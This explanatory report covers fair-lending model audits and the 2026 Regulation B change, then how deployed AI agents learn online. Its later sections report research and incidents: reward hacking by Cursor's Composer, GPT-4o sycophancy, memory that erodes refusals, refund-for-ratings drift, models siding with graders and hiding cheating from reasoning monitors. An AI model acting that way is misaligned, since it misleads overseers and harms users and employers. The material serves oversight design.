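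A lender could avoid both problems by deciding in advance how much accuracy it is willing to lose. The monitor noted that some lenders already do this. If a lender keeps using a model whose accuracy falls by up to 5 percent on newer loans, it can also accept a less discriminatory model that is up to 5 percent less accurate.

Upstart adopted nearly all of the monitor's other recommendations, according to Relman Colfax's 2024 final report. It improved the tests it ran before each model update and agreed to search for alternative models whenever a group's ratio fell below 0.90. Citing cost, it planned to use its newest search method mainly for ratios below 0.80. The monitor warned that if an alternative had to match the existing model's accuracy exactly, lenders would rarely adopt one and testing could become "window-dressing". Upstart said its stricter standard could still reduce disparities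 substantially, but the monitor did not verify this.

### Findings at other lenders

CFPB examinations suggest that Upstart was not unusual. In January 2025 the CFPB reported that examiners had found worse outcomes for Black and Hispanic applicants at credit card lenders. The examiners used freely available software to build alternatives to the lenders' models, keeping the same lending strategy and type of algorithm. For most of the models they reviewed, they found an alternative that appeared to reduce disparities meaningfully while predicting about as well.

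The examiners could see the lenders' real models and data, which makes this stronger evidence than a simulation. But the bureau gave no accuracy figures or approval ratios, and did not say how many lenders it examined, so outsiders can't judge what "comparable" accuracy meant.

Examiners found that staff at auto lenders kept inputs that improved accuracy at all, without measuring by how much. An input that barely improved predictions could therefore stay in the model even if it was closely related to race. The bureau told lenders to document the business need for each model, set a standard for meeting it, and record why they accepted or rejected alternatives.

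The findings came out on the last Friday before the change of administration, according to *The FinReg Frontier*, a podcast from the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke. The bureau's first official statement that it expected lenders to search for alternatives was a comment letter issued shortly before. Lenders therefore had little time to work under a clear federal expectation.

Massachusetts pursued a similar case under a different administration in Washington, and in July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay the state $2.5 million. The attorney general alleged that Earnest's model had used the average loan default rate at each applicant's college, which put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage, and that the company had not tested its models for disparate impact. The attorney general also alleged that Earnest had automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration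 status. The settlement required the company to test its models and adopt written controls. Because Earnest settled, no court decided whether the allegations were true.

### An audit covers one version

By the time Relman Colfax identified Model 2 as a likely improvement, Upstart had replaced the model that Model 2 was meant to improve. The monitor had begun with data from early 2021 and published its results in September 2022. Recommending Model 2 no longer made sense, so the monitor suggested that Upstart apply the same methods to future updates.

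This does not necessarily mean that Upstart was trying to avoid the audit. In its application to the CFPB, Upstart (2020) describes a model that learns from every loan made through its platform. An audit that takes more than a year will often finish after such a model has changed.

The ratio can change even if the model doesn't. Suppose scores in two groups follow bell curves with averages of 640 and 660 and a standard deviation of 50. With a cut-off of 600, the lender approves about 79 percent of the first group and 88 percent of the second, a ratio of 0.89. If it raises the cut-off to 640 in a recession, it approves 50 and 66 percent, and the ratio falls to 0.76. A new marketing campaign could also change the ratio by attracting different applicants. An audit result therefore applies to a particular combination of model, cut-off and applicants.

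### Certifying updates in advance

Auditors could try to approve a set of future models at once. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) studies how much data this would take. In its setup, a company tells the auditor which family of models it may switch to, such as all models of a certain type. The auditor sees a sample of the current model's decisions but not the model itself.

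Their main measure of fairness is the gap between two groups' approval rates. Let μ(*f*) be the gap that a model *f* produces. A permitted update is any model in the family for which

|μ(*f*) − μ(*f*\*)| ≤ ε,

where *f*\* is the model in the family whose gap is closest to the current model's, and ε is the tolerance. If the current gap is 15 points, the family contains a model with that gap and the tolerance is 2 points, the company can switch to any model in the family with a gap between 13 and 17 points.

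The main result is that an auditor can reliably find a permitted update from a limited sample if and only if there is a limit on how many different patterns of approvals the family can produce across the two groups. The auditor needs more data when the family is more flexible, and roughly four times as much when the tolerance is halved. But the auditor doesn't have to reconstruct the current model, and the flexibility that matters for the audit is never greater than the flexibility that determines how hard the model is to learn.

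Finding every permitted update is harder. Ajarra and Basu show how to do it when the model family is finite. For infinite families, they sample models and estimate what share of the family is permitted.

An earlier approach, by Yan and Zhang in 2022, allowed an update only if it left the decisions on selected audit cases unchanged. Ajarra and Basu point out that this would prevent almost any meaningful update. Their own definition lets a company replace the whole model, as long as the gap stays about the same.

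Audits can require a lot of data. An auditor can measure one model's gap to within 2 points using about 4,700 applicants from each group. For a family of 1,000 models, the paper's worst-case formula, taken literally, requires about 86,000 decisions for a tolerance of 5 points with 95 percent confidence. The experiments produced good estimates with far less data. With 1,000 samples, the average error in the estimated gap was about 2.3 points on criminal justice data and 0.8 points on student data, though neither dataset concerned lending.

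The theory assumes that the company describes its future models honestly, that the auditor knows which group each person belongs to, and that later applicants resemble those in the sample. All three assumptions are doubtful in lending, where the applicant pool changes and auditors usually have to estimate applicants' race.

Keeping the gap constant is also a questionable goal. The refit described earlier reduced the gap from 15 to 12 points, so a tolerance of 2 points would rule it out even though it was an improvement. The same tolerance would permit a model that approved 20 percent of one group and 35 percent of the other, because the gap would still be 15 points, although the ratio would fall to 0.57. A regulator would do better to set a maximum gap or a minimum ratio, along with a minimum approval rate for each group.

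### Three ways to audit a changing model

| Approach | What the auditor does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Audit every version | Tests each model before release | A full search for alternatives may take longer than the time between updates |
| Test the update procedure | Runs the retraining process on many past datasets | Future data may differ from all of them |
| Constrain updates | Blocks any update that breaks a fairness limit | The limit may allow other kinds of harm |

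Auditing every version is fairly practical because a lender can compare approval rates without waiting for defaults. It can run each new version on the same stored applications and calculate the ratio of approval rates that day. Searching for alternatives is much slower because it requires training many models and testing their accuracy. A lender could check the ratio at every refit and do a full search once a quarter, or sooner if the ratio fell. For online learning, it could check the ratio every hour, but some applicants would still receive decisions from versions that no one had compared with alternatives.

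Testing the update procedure takes more work at the start but less later. If an auditor runs the lender's retraining software on 59 independent past datasets and every resulting model has a ratio of at least 0.90, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that the procedure would fail less than 5 percent of the time on similar data. In practice, datasets from neighboring months overlap, so 59 successes would be weaker evidence. An error in the estimates of race could also affect all 59 tests.

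A constraint in the lender's software could block a discriminatory update before an auditor reviews it. For example, the software could reject any update that lowered the ratio below 0.90 on a fixed set of applications. But a lender could meet that limit by approving fewer people from the better-off group. If approval rates went from 45 and 60 percent to 45 and 50 percent, the ratio would rise from 0.75 to 0.90 with no additional approvals for the disadvantaged group. The fixed set of applications would also become less representative over time.

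It is probably best to constrain every update to a frequently updated scoring model and to run regular full audits to check that the constraint still measures the right thing. The constraint would stop sudden deterioration. The audits could find better models that the lender's update process had never considered and detect small declines that had added up over many updates.

### The 2026 change to Regulation B

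On April 22, 2026, the CFPB published *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, a final rule that took effect on July 21. It states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover disparate impact. Since 1977, Regulation B had said that Congress intended a disparate impact test to apply to lending. The bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, according to Orrick (2026), and adopted its November 2025 proposal largely unchanged.

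The bureau's main argument is that the Act's ban on discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics refers to a lender's reasons, not the effects of its actions, according to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* (2026). The bureau also noted that the Supreme Court has not recognized disparate impact under every antidiscrimination law, according to Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B* (2026). It concluded that following the text of the Act mattered more than the expectations people had formed under the old rule.

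Opponents note in NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) that congressional reports from the 1970s said disparate impact should apply to credit, and that courts and regulators had accepted this reading for decades. Congress also amended the Act several times without rejecting it.

Both sides rely on a 2015 Supreme Court decision about the Fair Housing Act. The court said that an antidiscrimination law covers disparate impact when its text refers to the consequences of actions and this reading fits the law's purpose. Part of the Fair Housing Act bans practices that "otherwise make unavailable" a home, which plainly refers to consequences. The bureau can point out that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has no such phrase. Its opponents can reply that the court also recognized disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act's section on lending, which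 lacks the phrase too.

The National Fair Housing Alliance and others have asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the rule. They argue that it conflicts with the Act, and that the bureau allowed too little time for comments, analyzed the costs badly and failed to answer important objections. They also challenge the acting director's authority. Relman Colfax, which monitored Upstart, is one of the firms representing the plaintiffs, so it now has a stake in the dispute. The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule while it considers the case.

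Applicants can still bring disparate impact claims under the Act, but they would have to persuade a court to reject the bureau's reading. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, courts no longer have to defer to an agency's interpretation of an unclear law. This helps anyone challenging the new rule, though it would also have helped a lender challenging the old one.

Disparate impact claims remain available for mortgages and other home-related loans under the Fair Housing Act. The Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed in January 2026 to repeal its disparate impact rules, but the Supreme Court's decision would still apply. For credit cards, car loans and personal loans, applicants depend mainly on state law. The NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong protections. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that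 decisions with a disparate impact may break state law.

Intentional discrimination remains illegal everywhere in the United States, so lenders still need to check for close proxies. But the new official commentary covers a neutral input only if the lender designed or used it as a proxy, intending to help or harm people because of a protected characteristic. A lender might worry that this could apply to a model it chose in order to approve more Black applicants. The rule doesn't say that searching for a less discriminatory model is illegal, but lenders may search less if they think searching is legally risky and see no federal penalty for skipping it.

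The rule also stops for-profit lenders from using race, color, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for special programs for disadvantaged applicants. During the monitorship, Upstart had offered to create such a program with lower interest rates, but the monitor and the two advocacy groups declined to help design or endorse it.

Lenders have little financial reason to search for fairer alternatives to their models, so the search was especially vulnerable to a change in legal interpretation. Checking a model's accuracy helps a lender avoid losses on bad loans, but ending the search for a fairer model may save it money, as the expected loss to Upstart's investors suggests. Relman Colfax based its standard for acceptable alternatives on what a court might require under disparate impact doctrine, and CFPB examiners relied on the same doctrine when they told lenders to search. The software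 and statistical methods still work, but whether a lender has to use them now depends on the type of loan and the state where the applicant lives.

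## How AI agents learn after deployment and what has gone wrong

Lending controls apply to an identifiable version of a model, which validators can approve and auditors can test. An AI agent is a model, usually a large language model, that takes actions over many steps with tools such as a web browser, a code editor or a payment system. Its behavior depends on the model's weights, its instructions, its notes from earlier tasks and the programs it can run. Any of these can change after release, which makes it harder to identify a version of the agent to approve and test.

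### Three ways an agent changes

The weights of deployed language models typically stay fixed, according to *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers. A developer who wants an agent to learn from use can train the weights on live feedback, or let the agent save notes, instructions and programs for later tasks. An agent can also change without learning if its supplier replaces the underlying model.

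| Route | What changes | How fast | Is there a fixed version to inspect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on live feedback | The model's weights | Every few hours in the fastest known products | Yes, if the developer saves each version |
| Growing memory or instructions | Saved notes, standing instructions and reusable programs | After any task | Only if the developer saves the memory along with the model |
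| Replacement by the supplier | The whole underlying model | Every few months, or without notice | The supplier has one, but the agent's developer may not |

Memory makes it hard to count the versions of an agent. If 10,000 customers each have an agent with its own notes, the developer has one set of weights and 10,000 agents that may behave differently. Testing the model with an empty memory would not show how any of them behaves.

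Suppliers can also change a model without changing its name. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, in about a year. OpenAI did not announce the April 2025 update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. A business whose agent relied on a model updated this way would be like a bank that uses a vendor's secret model, and might learn of the change only from its own tests. A developer can avoid this by building on a model it can download. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, built two successive versions of its coding agent on the same open-source model, Kimi K2.5.

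### Products trained on live feedback

Cursor has published the clearest accounts of training on live feedback. Its Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how the company trains it with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that actions with higher scores become more likely. In their simplified example, a suggestion scores 0.75 if the user accepts it, −0.25 if the user rejects it, and 0 if Tab shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, showing a suggestion earns on average

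0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25,

so the model does best by making only suggestions with at least a 25 percent chance of acceptance. Releasing a new version and collecting the data for the next one takes one and a half to two hours.

The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. That works out to about 1 percent more accepted suggestions (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the main benefit was fewer unwanted interruptions.

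Cursor later applied the method to Composer, an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company turns users' responses into scores, adjusts all the model's weights, tests the new version and releases it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours. In a live comparison, 2.3 percent more of the agent's edits stayed in users' code, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.1 percent and delays fell by 10.3 percent. None of these measures shows whether the code was secure.

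Despite the names, neither product is strictly an online learning system, because each update is a separate version that Cursor could store and restore. Composer's training most resembles automated refit in lending, but with up to 1,750 versions a year instead of 12. It is unclear from the account whether a person approves each version.

Companies also train simpler systems that are not agents this way. The Chinese shopping site Taobao updated its search suggestions daily using customers' clicks, and the daily updates increased click-through rates in a ten-day live test described in *AIGQ* (2026). *SalesLoop* (2026) reports a 160-day live test of a system that ranks sales leads and learns from which leads become customers. The system raised sales by 4.7 percent in one Chinese province and 8.7 percent in another. Both tests show that companies can keep training on live feedback long enough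 to measure the results.

### Scoring well without doing well

Live training gives a model many chances for reward hacking, which means raising its score in ways its developers did not intend. When Cursor trained its model Composer this way, it at first discarded any example in which Composer sent an invalid command to a tool. Composer learned to send invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because those failures didn't count against it. It was as if borrowers who expected to default could remove their loans from the lender's records. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

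Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it lost no points for code it had not written. Asking is often right, but the scoring gave the model no reason to stop. Staff noticed that it was making fewer edits and changed the scoring.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make reward hacking easier to catch, because a customer whose work is left unfinished complains, while a model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score. This argument is reasonable for failures that users notice and dislike, but it does not help when users enjoy the faulty behavior.

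An experiment on Meta's chatbot shows how that can happen. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which replies would receive a heart emoji. They used its predictions, along with scores for helpfulness and safety, to train three versions of the chatbot, then tested each version on at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts in training | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
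|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye. The version with the most weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly while the user was still typing. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. Since only about one message in 1,000 receives a heart, the 28 percent gain amounted to roughly 280 extra hearts per million messages. The model that predicted hearts also tended to give lower scores to appropriate refusals, because users rarely reward them.

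Han and colleagues ran the test live, but they trained each version in advance on stored reactions. The result is therefore good evidence about user approval as a training signal but only indirect evidence about continuous learning.

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

In the best-known failure of this kind, OpenAI released an update on April 24 and 25, 2025, that made GPT-4o sycophantic, or excessively agreeable. OpenAI said the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

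The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main signal limiting sycophancy. The company also found that the model's memory of a user sometimes made the sycophancy worse. It did not measure how much of the problem came from the ratings.

Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead because of the positive user results. Those results were weak evidence because the trial measured user approval, including thumbs-up ratings, and a model that had learned to win approval would do well in it.

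By Sunday, April 27, staff could see that something was wrong. They changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. They could restore it because they still had an unchanged copy.

This failure occurred in a deployed model, but the model was not learning continuously. OpenAI had trained it as a separate version, tested it and decided to release it. Human approval before release therefore offers limited protection if the evidence people rely on has the same bias as the training signal.

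### Agents that build up memory

Evidence about memory comes mainly from experiments. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that worked on ordinary software problems for three rounds and saved the strategies it learned, while its weights stayed the same. The agent refused 99.4 percent of requests to write harmful code before this practice and 54.4 percent afterwards. The share it successfully carried out rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent. Telling the agent to treat its memories only as references raised refusals to just 66.9 percent.

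In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in all seven models they tested, although every saved memory came from a harmless task. They also replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length to check whether a longer prompt alone was the cause. The table shows the share of harmful web-browsing tasks that agents carried out.

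| Model | No memory | With memory | Longer instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The cause was therefore the content of the memories, which covered how to complete tasks but included no cases in which the right choice was to stop. When the researchers added memories of refusals, the agents became safer but also refused more harmless requests.

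Feedback can reinforce bad behavior. In a simulation by Shao and colleagues, a customer service agent behaved well for 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 its safety had collapsed, because it had learned to associate refunds with good ratings. The researchers measured safety with only ten test questions, so the exact timing means little. But the mechanism is easy to understand, since the agent could get good ratings by granting refunds at its employer's expense.

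*MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied biased feedback more systematically. Simulated users praised risky shortcuts and criticized cautious answers, and the agent saved its answers and the feedback. Over three rounds, the share of unsafe answers from the model Llama-3.3-70B rose from 83 to 90 percent with the feedback and went from 82 to 81 percent without it. Both shares started high because the researchers had already put misleading notes in the agent's memory.

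Updates can also cause safety failures in agents built on newer models. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested personal assistants built on Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.6 Luna that could update their instructions, memory or tools during ordinary tasks, and compared each with a twin that could not. The updating assistants usually completed more tasks, but they also had safety failures that their twins avoided, such as revealing access information that a task did not require. The researchers searched for such cases and chose tests that the twins passed, so the results show that updates can cause failures, but not how often they would in normal use.

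### Agents that rewrite or retrain themselves

Some agents improve by rewriting their own programs. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that checks a user's permission before every protected action. To save time, a revised version stores the result and checks again only when the user's access token changes. The new version passes every test. Later, the service begins letting users act on permission borrowed from someone else. That permission can end without the token changing, in which case the program keeps acting on it.

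In their experiment, language models repeatedly edited such programs, and the researchers then changed how permissions worked. When the system kept choosing programs by their old test scores, it was still running an unsafe one in 22 of 48 cases, although it had a correct alternative stored each time. This failure resembles drift in lending, though all 22 cases came from one editing model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

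Testing an update when the agent adopts it may also reveal little about how the agent will perform on later tasks. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), such tests agreed with results on new tasks only about 56 percent of the time. *DoppelVet* (2026) studied agents that went through ten rounds of updates with no monitoring and no way to undo changes. The agents adopted at least one harmful update in 47 percent of runs. Their safety declined at some point in 30 percent of runs but was still lower at the end in only 8 percent, so some of the damage was temporary.

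Training a model's weights on its own output can weaken its safety too. Shao and colleagues tested models that had learned by inventing coding problems and solving them. All became less safe, even when the training data contained nothing harmful. Their safety, measured every ten steps, declined gradually, unlike the sudden change in the refund simulation. Extra safety training afterwards raised one model's rate of safe responses from 59.5 to 62.75 percent, still below its original level.

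A related experiment, *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025), found that models that at first followed their rules drifted away from them when breaking them brought higher rewards. In groups of agents, rule-breaking spread by imitation.

### Siding with the grader

The failures so far involve models that learned particular tricks. A model might also learn a more general strategy, which is to work out what its grader rewards and do that. The grader is whatever scores the model's answers during training. Such a model is hard to identify, because it behaves just like a well-intentioned one as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

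In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI found a way to distinguish seeking reward from doing what developers want. They took four versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run, which included no safety training, and trained copies of each on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI leaders who wanted honesty. Another copy's documents reversed these preferences. A model that aims only to do what its developers want should follow the leaders' preference in both cases.

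In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version therefore responded much more to the grader's apparent preferences. A second test, which gave the model an incentive to falsify a report, had a similar result. The researchers also tested harmless preferences about coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 sets of tasks, later versions were more likely to follow the grader's preferences when these conflicted with those of users or developers. Their behavior changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader. The shift toward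 the grader's preferences was clear on some tasks, but smaller and uncertain on others.

These experiments used research versions of a model, from a single training run, that the public never used. The grader was mostly automated software, not a customer. But a product trained on live feedback is also graded, by its users and by the software that turns their reactions into scores. If more training makes a model more attentive to its grader, a product that trains every few hours could develop the same tendency after release. Nobody has tested this on a live product.

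### How user feedback differs from loan repayment

The table compares a typical credit scoring model with an agent that learns from its users' reactions.

| Question | Credit scoring model | Agent trained on user feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Who produces the label? | The borrower, by repaying or defaulting | The user, by accepting, rating or complaining |
| How soon does it arrive? | About a year after the loan | Often within an hour |
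| How many cases get one? | Nearly all approved loans | As few as one message in 1,000 |
| Can the system influence it? | Slightly, through the decision and the loan's terms | Yes, through its tone, its timing and what it chooses to do |
| Which outcomes stay hidden? | How refused applicants would have repaid | Reactions to actions it never took, and harm the user never notices |

The biggest difference between a credit scoring model and an AI agent is how easily each can influence the label. The scoring model produces a number and has no further contact with the borrower. A high interest rate can push someone into default, and payment relief can hide a default, but the model cannot persuade anyone to record an unpaid loan as repaid. An agent deals directly with the user who will judge it, so it can flatter the user, grant a refund, avoid a task it might fail or end the conversation at a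 pleasant moment. The products and experiments above include an example of each.

Some feedback on agents is closer to loan repayment because it records what happened, such as whether a sales lead became a customer or whether an edit to a company's code was kept through later work. But even these labels can mislead. A customer may regret the purchase, and a security flaw can stay in the code because nobody has noticed it.

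Both kinds of system have selective labels, since Tab gets no feedback on suggestions it does not show. Exploration is much less harmful for Tab than for a lender, though, because an unwanted suggestion only distracts a programmer for a moment. For an agent that can send payments or delete files, trying an unfamiliar action could do as much harm as a loan default, or more.

Fast feedback on an agent's work also often records only a user's first impression. Lenders mostly avoid this problem because they wait for the outcome they care about, which is whether the borrower repays. If a bug in code written by Composer took 30 days to surface, Cursor could have released 144 newer versions by then, all trained on data that counted the faulty edit as a success.

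## Applying lending controls to agents that learn online

Suppose an online retailer uses an AI agent for customer service. Each day the agent receives 1,000 refund requests. It approves 600, at an average of $50 each, refuses 300 and passes 100 to staff, including every request above $200. About 100 of the 1,000 customers leave a rating. Every night, software retrains the agent's weights on those ratings and releases the new version without human approval. Customers who get refunds tend to leave better ratings, so the training pushes the agent toward approving refunds.

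The retailer can store the version produced each night, so this is a very fast automated refit. But nobody decides whether to release each update, which is the feature of online learning that matters most for supervision. If an agent changed after every conversation, its owner would have to create versions by saving its state at set times.

The table lists what each lending control relies on and whether the refund agent provides it.

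| Control | What it relies on in lending | Does the refund agent provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Version approval | A fixed version and a decision to release it | A new version every day, but no decision |
| Cumulative change limit | A measure of how far decisions have moved | Yes for refunds, no for what the agent writes |
| Drift monitoring | An outcome the model can barely influence | Not if the outcome is a rating |
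| Exploration | An affordable way to learn about refused cases | Yes, for small refunds |
| Stated reasons | A person to inform, and reasons the lender can calculate | A person, but no reliable reasons |
| Outcome audits | Identifiable people and comparable decisions | Mostly |
| Independent validation | Time to test a version before it changes | No |
| Resident examination | Full records, and legal power over the firm | Records if the retailer keeps them, but no such power |

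### Approving a version and limiting later changes

Banks can approve individual versions of a scoring model because each stays in use for months. The retailer's staff can't examine a new agent every morning, but they can examine one version thoroughly, freeze it and compare every later version with it.

This reference version has to include everything that affects the agent's behavior: its weights, instructions, saved notes, tools and spending limit. Raising the limit from $200 to $500 could matter more than a month of retraining, even though it wouldn't change any weights. If the weights take up 140 gigabytes, a year of nightly versions would need about 51 terabytes of storage, which many companies could afford. A retailer that rents its model from a supplier would need a contract that requires the supplier to keep old versions available.

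Before each release, software disconnects the payment system so that no money moves, then runs the new version and the reference on 2,000 requests held out from training. This test is harder than rescoring old loan applications because the new version may ask a question that the original customer never answered. Another model then has to play the customer, and its answers may be unrealistic.

Language models can also decide the same request differently from one run to the next. Suppose the reference gives different decisions on 3 percent of requests when run twice. The retailer could set an update budget with two limits: a new version's decisions may differ from the reference's on at most 8 percent of requests, and its approval rate must be less than 3 points from the reference's. The first limit catches an update that pays the wrong customers and refuses the right ones in equal numbers,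 which leaves the approval rate unchanged.

The limit on the approval rate catches slow drift. Suppose the ratings raise that rate by 0.2 points a night. Chance can move the measured difference by about a point, so a comparison with the previous night's version would miss the change. Around the 15th night, the rate is 3 points above the reference, and the software blocks the release. By then the agent has paid about 210 extra refunds, worth $10,500. Without the limit, it would be approving 78 percent of requests after 90 nights and overpaying by $9,000 a day.

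The held-out tests also need requests that the agent should refuse, such as one from a customer who wants the money sent to someone else's card. If a version refuses every one of 300 such requests, the retailer can be 95 percent confident that it would accept no more than about 1 percent of similar ones.

Testing every night makes a mistake more likely to slip through. If a test misses a fault 5 percent of the time and training keeps reproducing that fault, there is about an even chance that the test will miss it at least once in 14 nights. Staff should therefore find the cause of a failed test before the software trains and tests again. They should also regularly replace some of the test requests, so that the retailer does not end up selecting versions that happen to suit those requests.

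### Monitoring outcomes and rolling back

A lender can eventually check its predictions against repayment. The refund agent's ratings arrive sooner, but the agent can raise them by giving customers refunds. The retailer needs an outcome that the agent can't improve so easily, such as the results of the warehouse's inspection of returned goods. If the average rating rises from 3.9 to 4.3 stars while the share of returns that match the customer's complaint falls from 90 to 80 percent, the agent is probably giving refunds to get better ratings.

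An inspection takes perhaps two weeks, so the retailer also needs earlier signals. It can run the reference version of the agent on each day's requests, as a lender can with an old scoring model. This helps separate changes in the agent from changes in customers' behavior, such as a rush of justified claims after the retailer ships a batch of faulty kettles.

The retailer could also change what the training rewards. If refunded customers give 4.6 stars on average and refused customers 2.6, the software could score each conversation against the average for its outcome. A 3-star refusal would then count as a success and a 4-star refund as a failure. This would remove the automatic reward for giving refunds, but the agent could still gain by refusing good-natured customers, who rate generously anyway.

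A rollback trigger is a rule, set in advance, for restoring the reference version without waiting for a meeting. The retailer might use three:

- Refunds in any hour reach twice the usual amount.
- The live agent sends money to a card that does not belong to the customer.
- Staff who review a random sample of decisions find at least 25 wrong ones in a week.

Refunds average $1,250 an hour, so the hourly trigger would limit the extra loss to about that much, plus whatever the agent paid while the software switched versions. Restoring the reference is safer than restoring the previous night's version, which may have the same fault.

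The retailer must also pause training and set aside the recent ratings, or the next night's training could recreate the fault from the same data. If the agent saves notes, the software has to restore those too.

### Exploration and human review

Like a lender, the retailer has selective labels. Refused customers keep their goods, so warehouse staff never find out whether they were telling the truth. To learn more, the retailer could approve one in 20 refused requests at random. This would add about 15 refunds a day, costing $750 in total, some of which would go to customers who deserved it.

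Separate software should choose these cases, because an agent that did its own exploring might also try unfamiliar actions, such as sending money to a new account. An agent that can delete files or make large payments should explore only in a simulation.

Having staff review a random sample of requests is a cheaper way to check refusals. Suppose they review 50 requests a day, drawn from both approvals and refusals, and decide each one before seeing the agent's answer. At six minutes each, this takes five hours of staff time a day.

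A single day's sample is weak evidence of the agent's error rate. If 4 percent of its decisions are wrong, reviewers will find two errors a day on average, but by chance they will find four or more about one day in seven. At that rate, a week's sample of 350 will contain 14 errors on average and will reach the trigger of 25 by chance in fewer than one week in 100. If the true error rate doubles to 8 percent, a full week's sample will reach the trigger about three times in four.

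Random review works poorly for rare errors. If reviewers check 1,500 cases in a month and find no payments to the wrong person, the agent could still be making as many as two a day. The retailer therefore also needs software that checks every payment for such errors. The retailer should also hide from the agent which cases staff will review, so that training can't teach it to behave well only in those cases.

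### Why stated reasons transfer badly

The requirement to state reasons for a decision is the hardest lending control to apply to agents. A lender can calculate how much each input lowered an applicant's score. An agent can write a fluent explanation of its decision, but the same training shaped both, so the explanation may not give the actual reasons.

An experiment at OpenAI shows how training can make such explanations less reliable. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues trained a model on coding tasks, where it sometimes cheated to pass the tests. A second model read the first model's written reasoning, and the training penalized reasoning that revealed cheating. A little of this pressure improved the model's behavior, but with too much, the model still cheated often and learned to write reasoning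 that didn't reveal it. Someone who judged the model by its written reasoning would have overestimated how much its behavior had improved.

The researchers therefore advise against putting strong training pressure on a model's written reasoning. They studied coding, not customer service, but the retailer faces the same risk. If staff noticed the agent writing "this customer may leave a bad review" and penalized that sentence, the agent might stop writing it but keep giving in to threats.

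Customer ratings could unintentionally have a similar effect. Customers rate the explanation along with the decision, so the training rewards reasons they like. This pressure might also spread to the agent's private reasoning, because the same weights produce the reasoning and the explanation, though OpenAI's experiment does not show that it would.

The retailer can leave the agent's private reasoning out of the training score and store it as a clue, not as proof. It can also require the agent to choose a reason from the refund policy, such as "returned after 30 days," and use ordinary software to check the dates. This shows that the decision was justified, which is what matters to most customers, but it doesn't show that the agent made the decision for that reason.

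To investigate the real cause of a decision, staff need a log that records, for each request, which version of the agent decided, what it could see, every tool it used, its randomness settings and the message it sent. Staff can then rerun the stored version with one fact changed. Suppose the agent approved a refund and wrote that it did so because the item arrived damaged, but the customer had also threatened to leave a one-star review. Staff rerun the case 20 times with the threat and get 16 approvals, then 20 times without it and get 5. The threat affected the decision, although the agent didn't mention it.

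This test works for refunds because few facts matter and the task is short, though staff still have to guess which fact to change. When an agent takes hundreds of steps, one early change can alter the rest of the task, and the comparison no longer isolates a cause. Some agents also affect people who never receive a decision or a notice, such as patients at a hospital whose software has a security flaw left by a coding agent.

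### Auditing outcomes and validating the training

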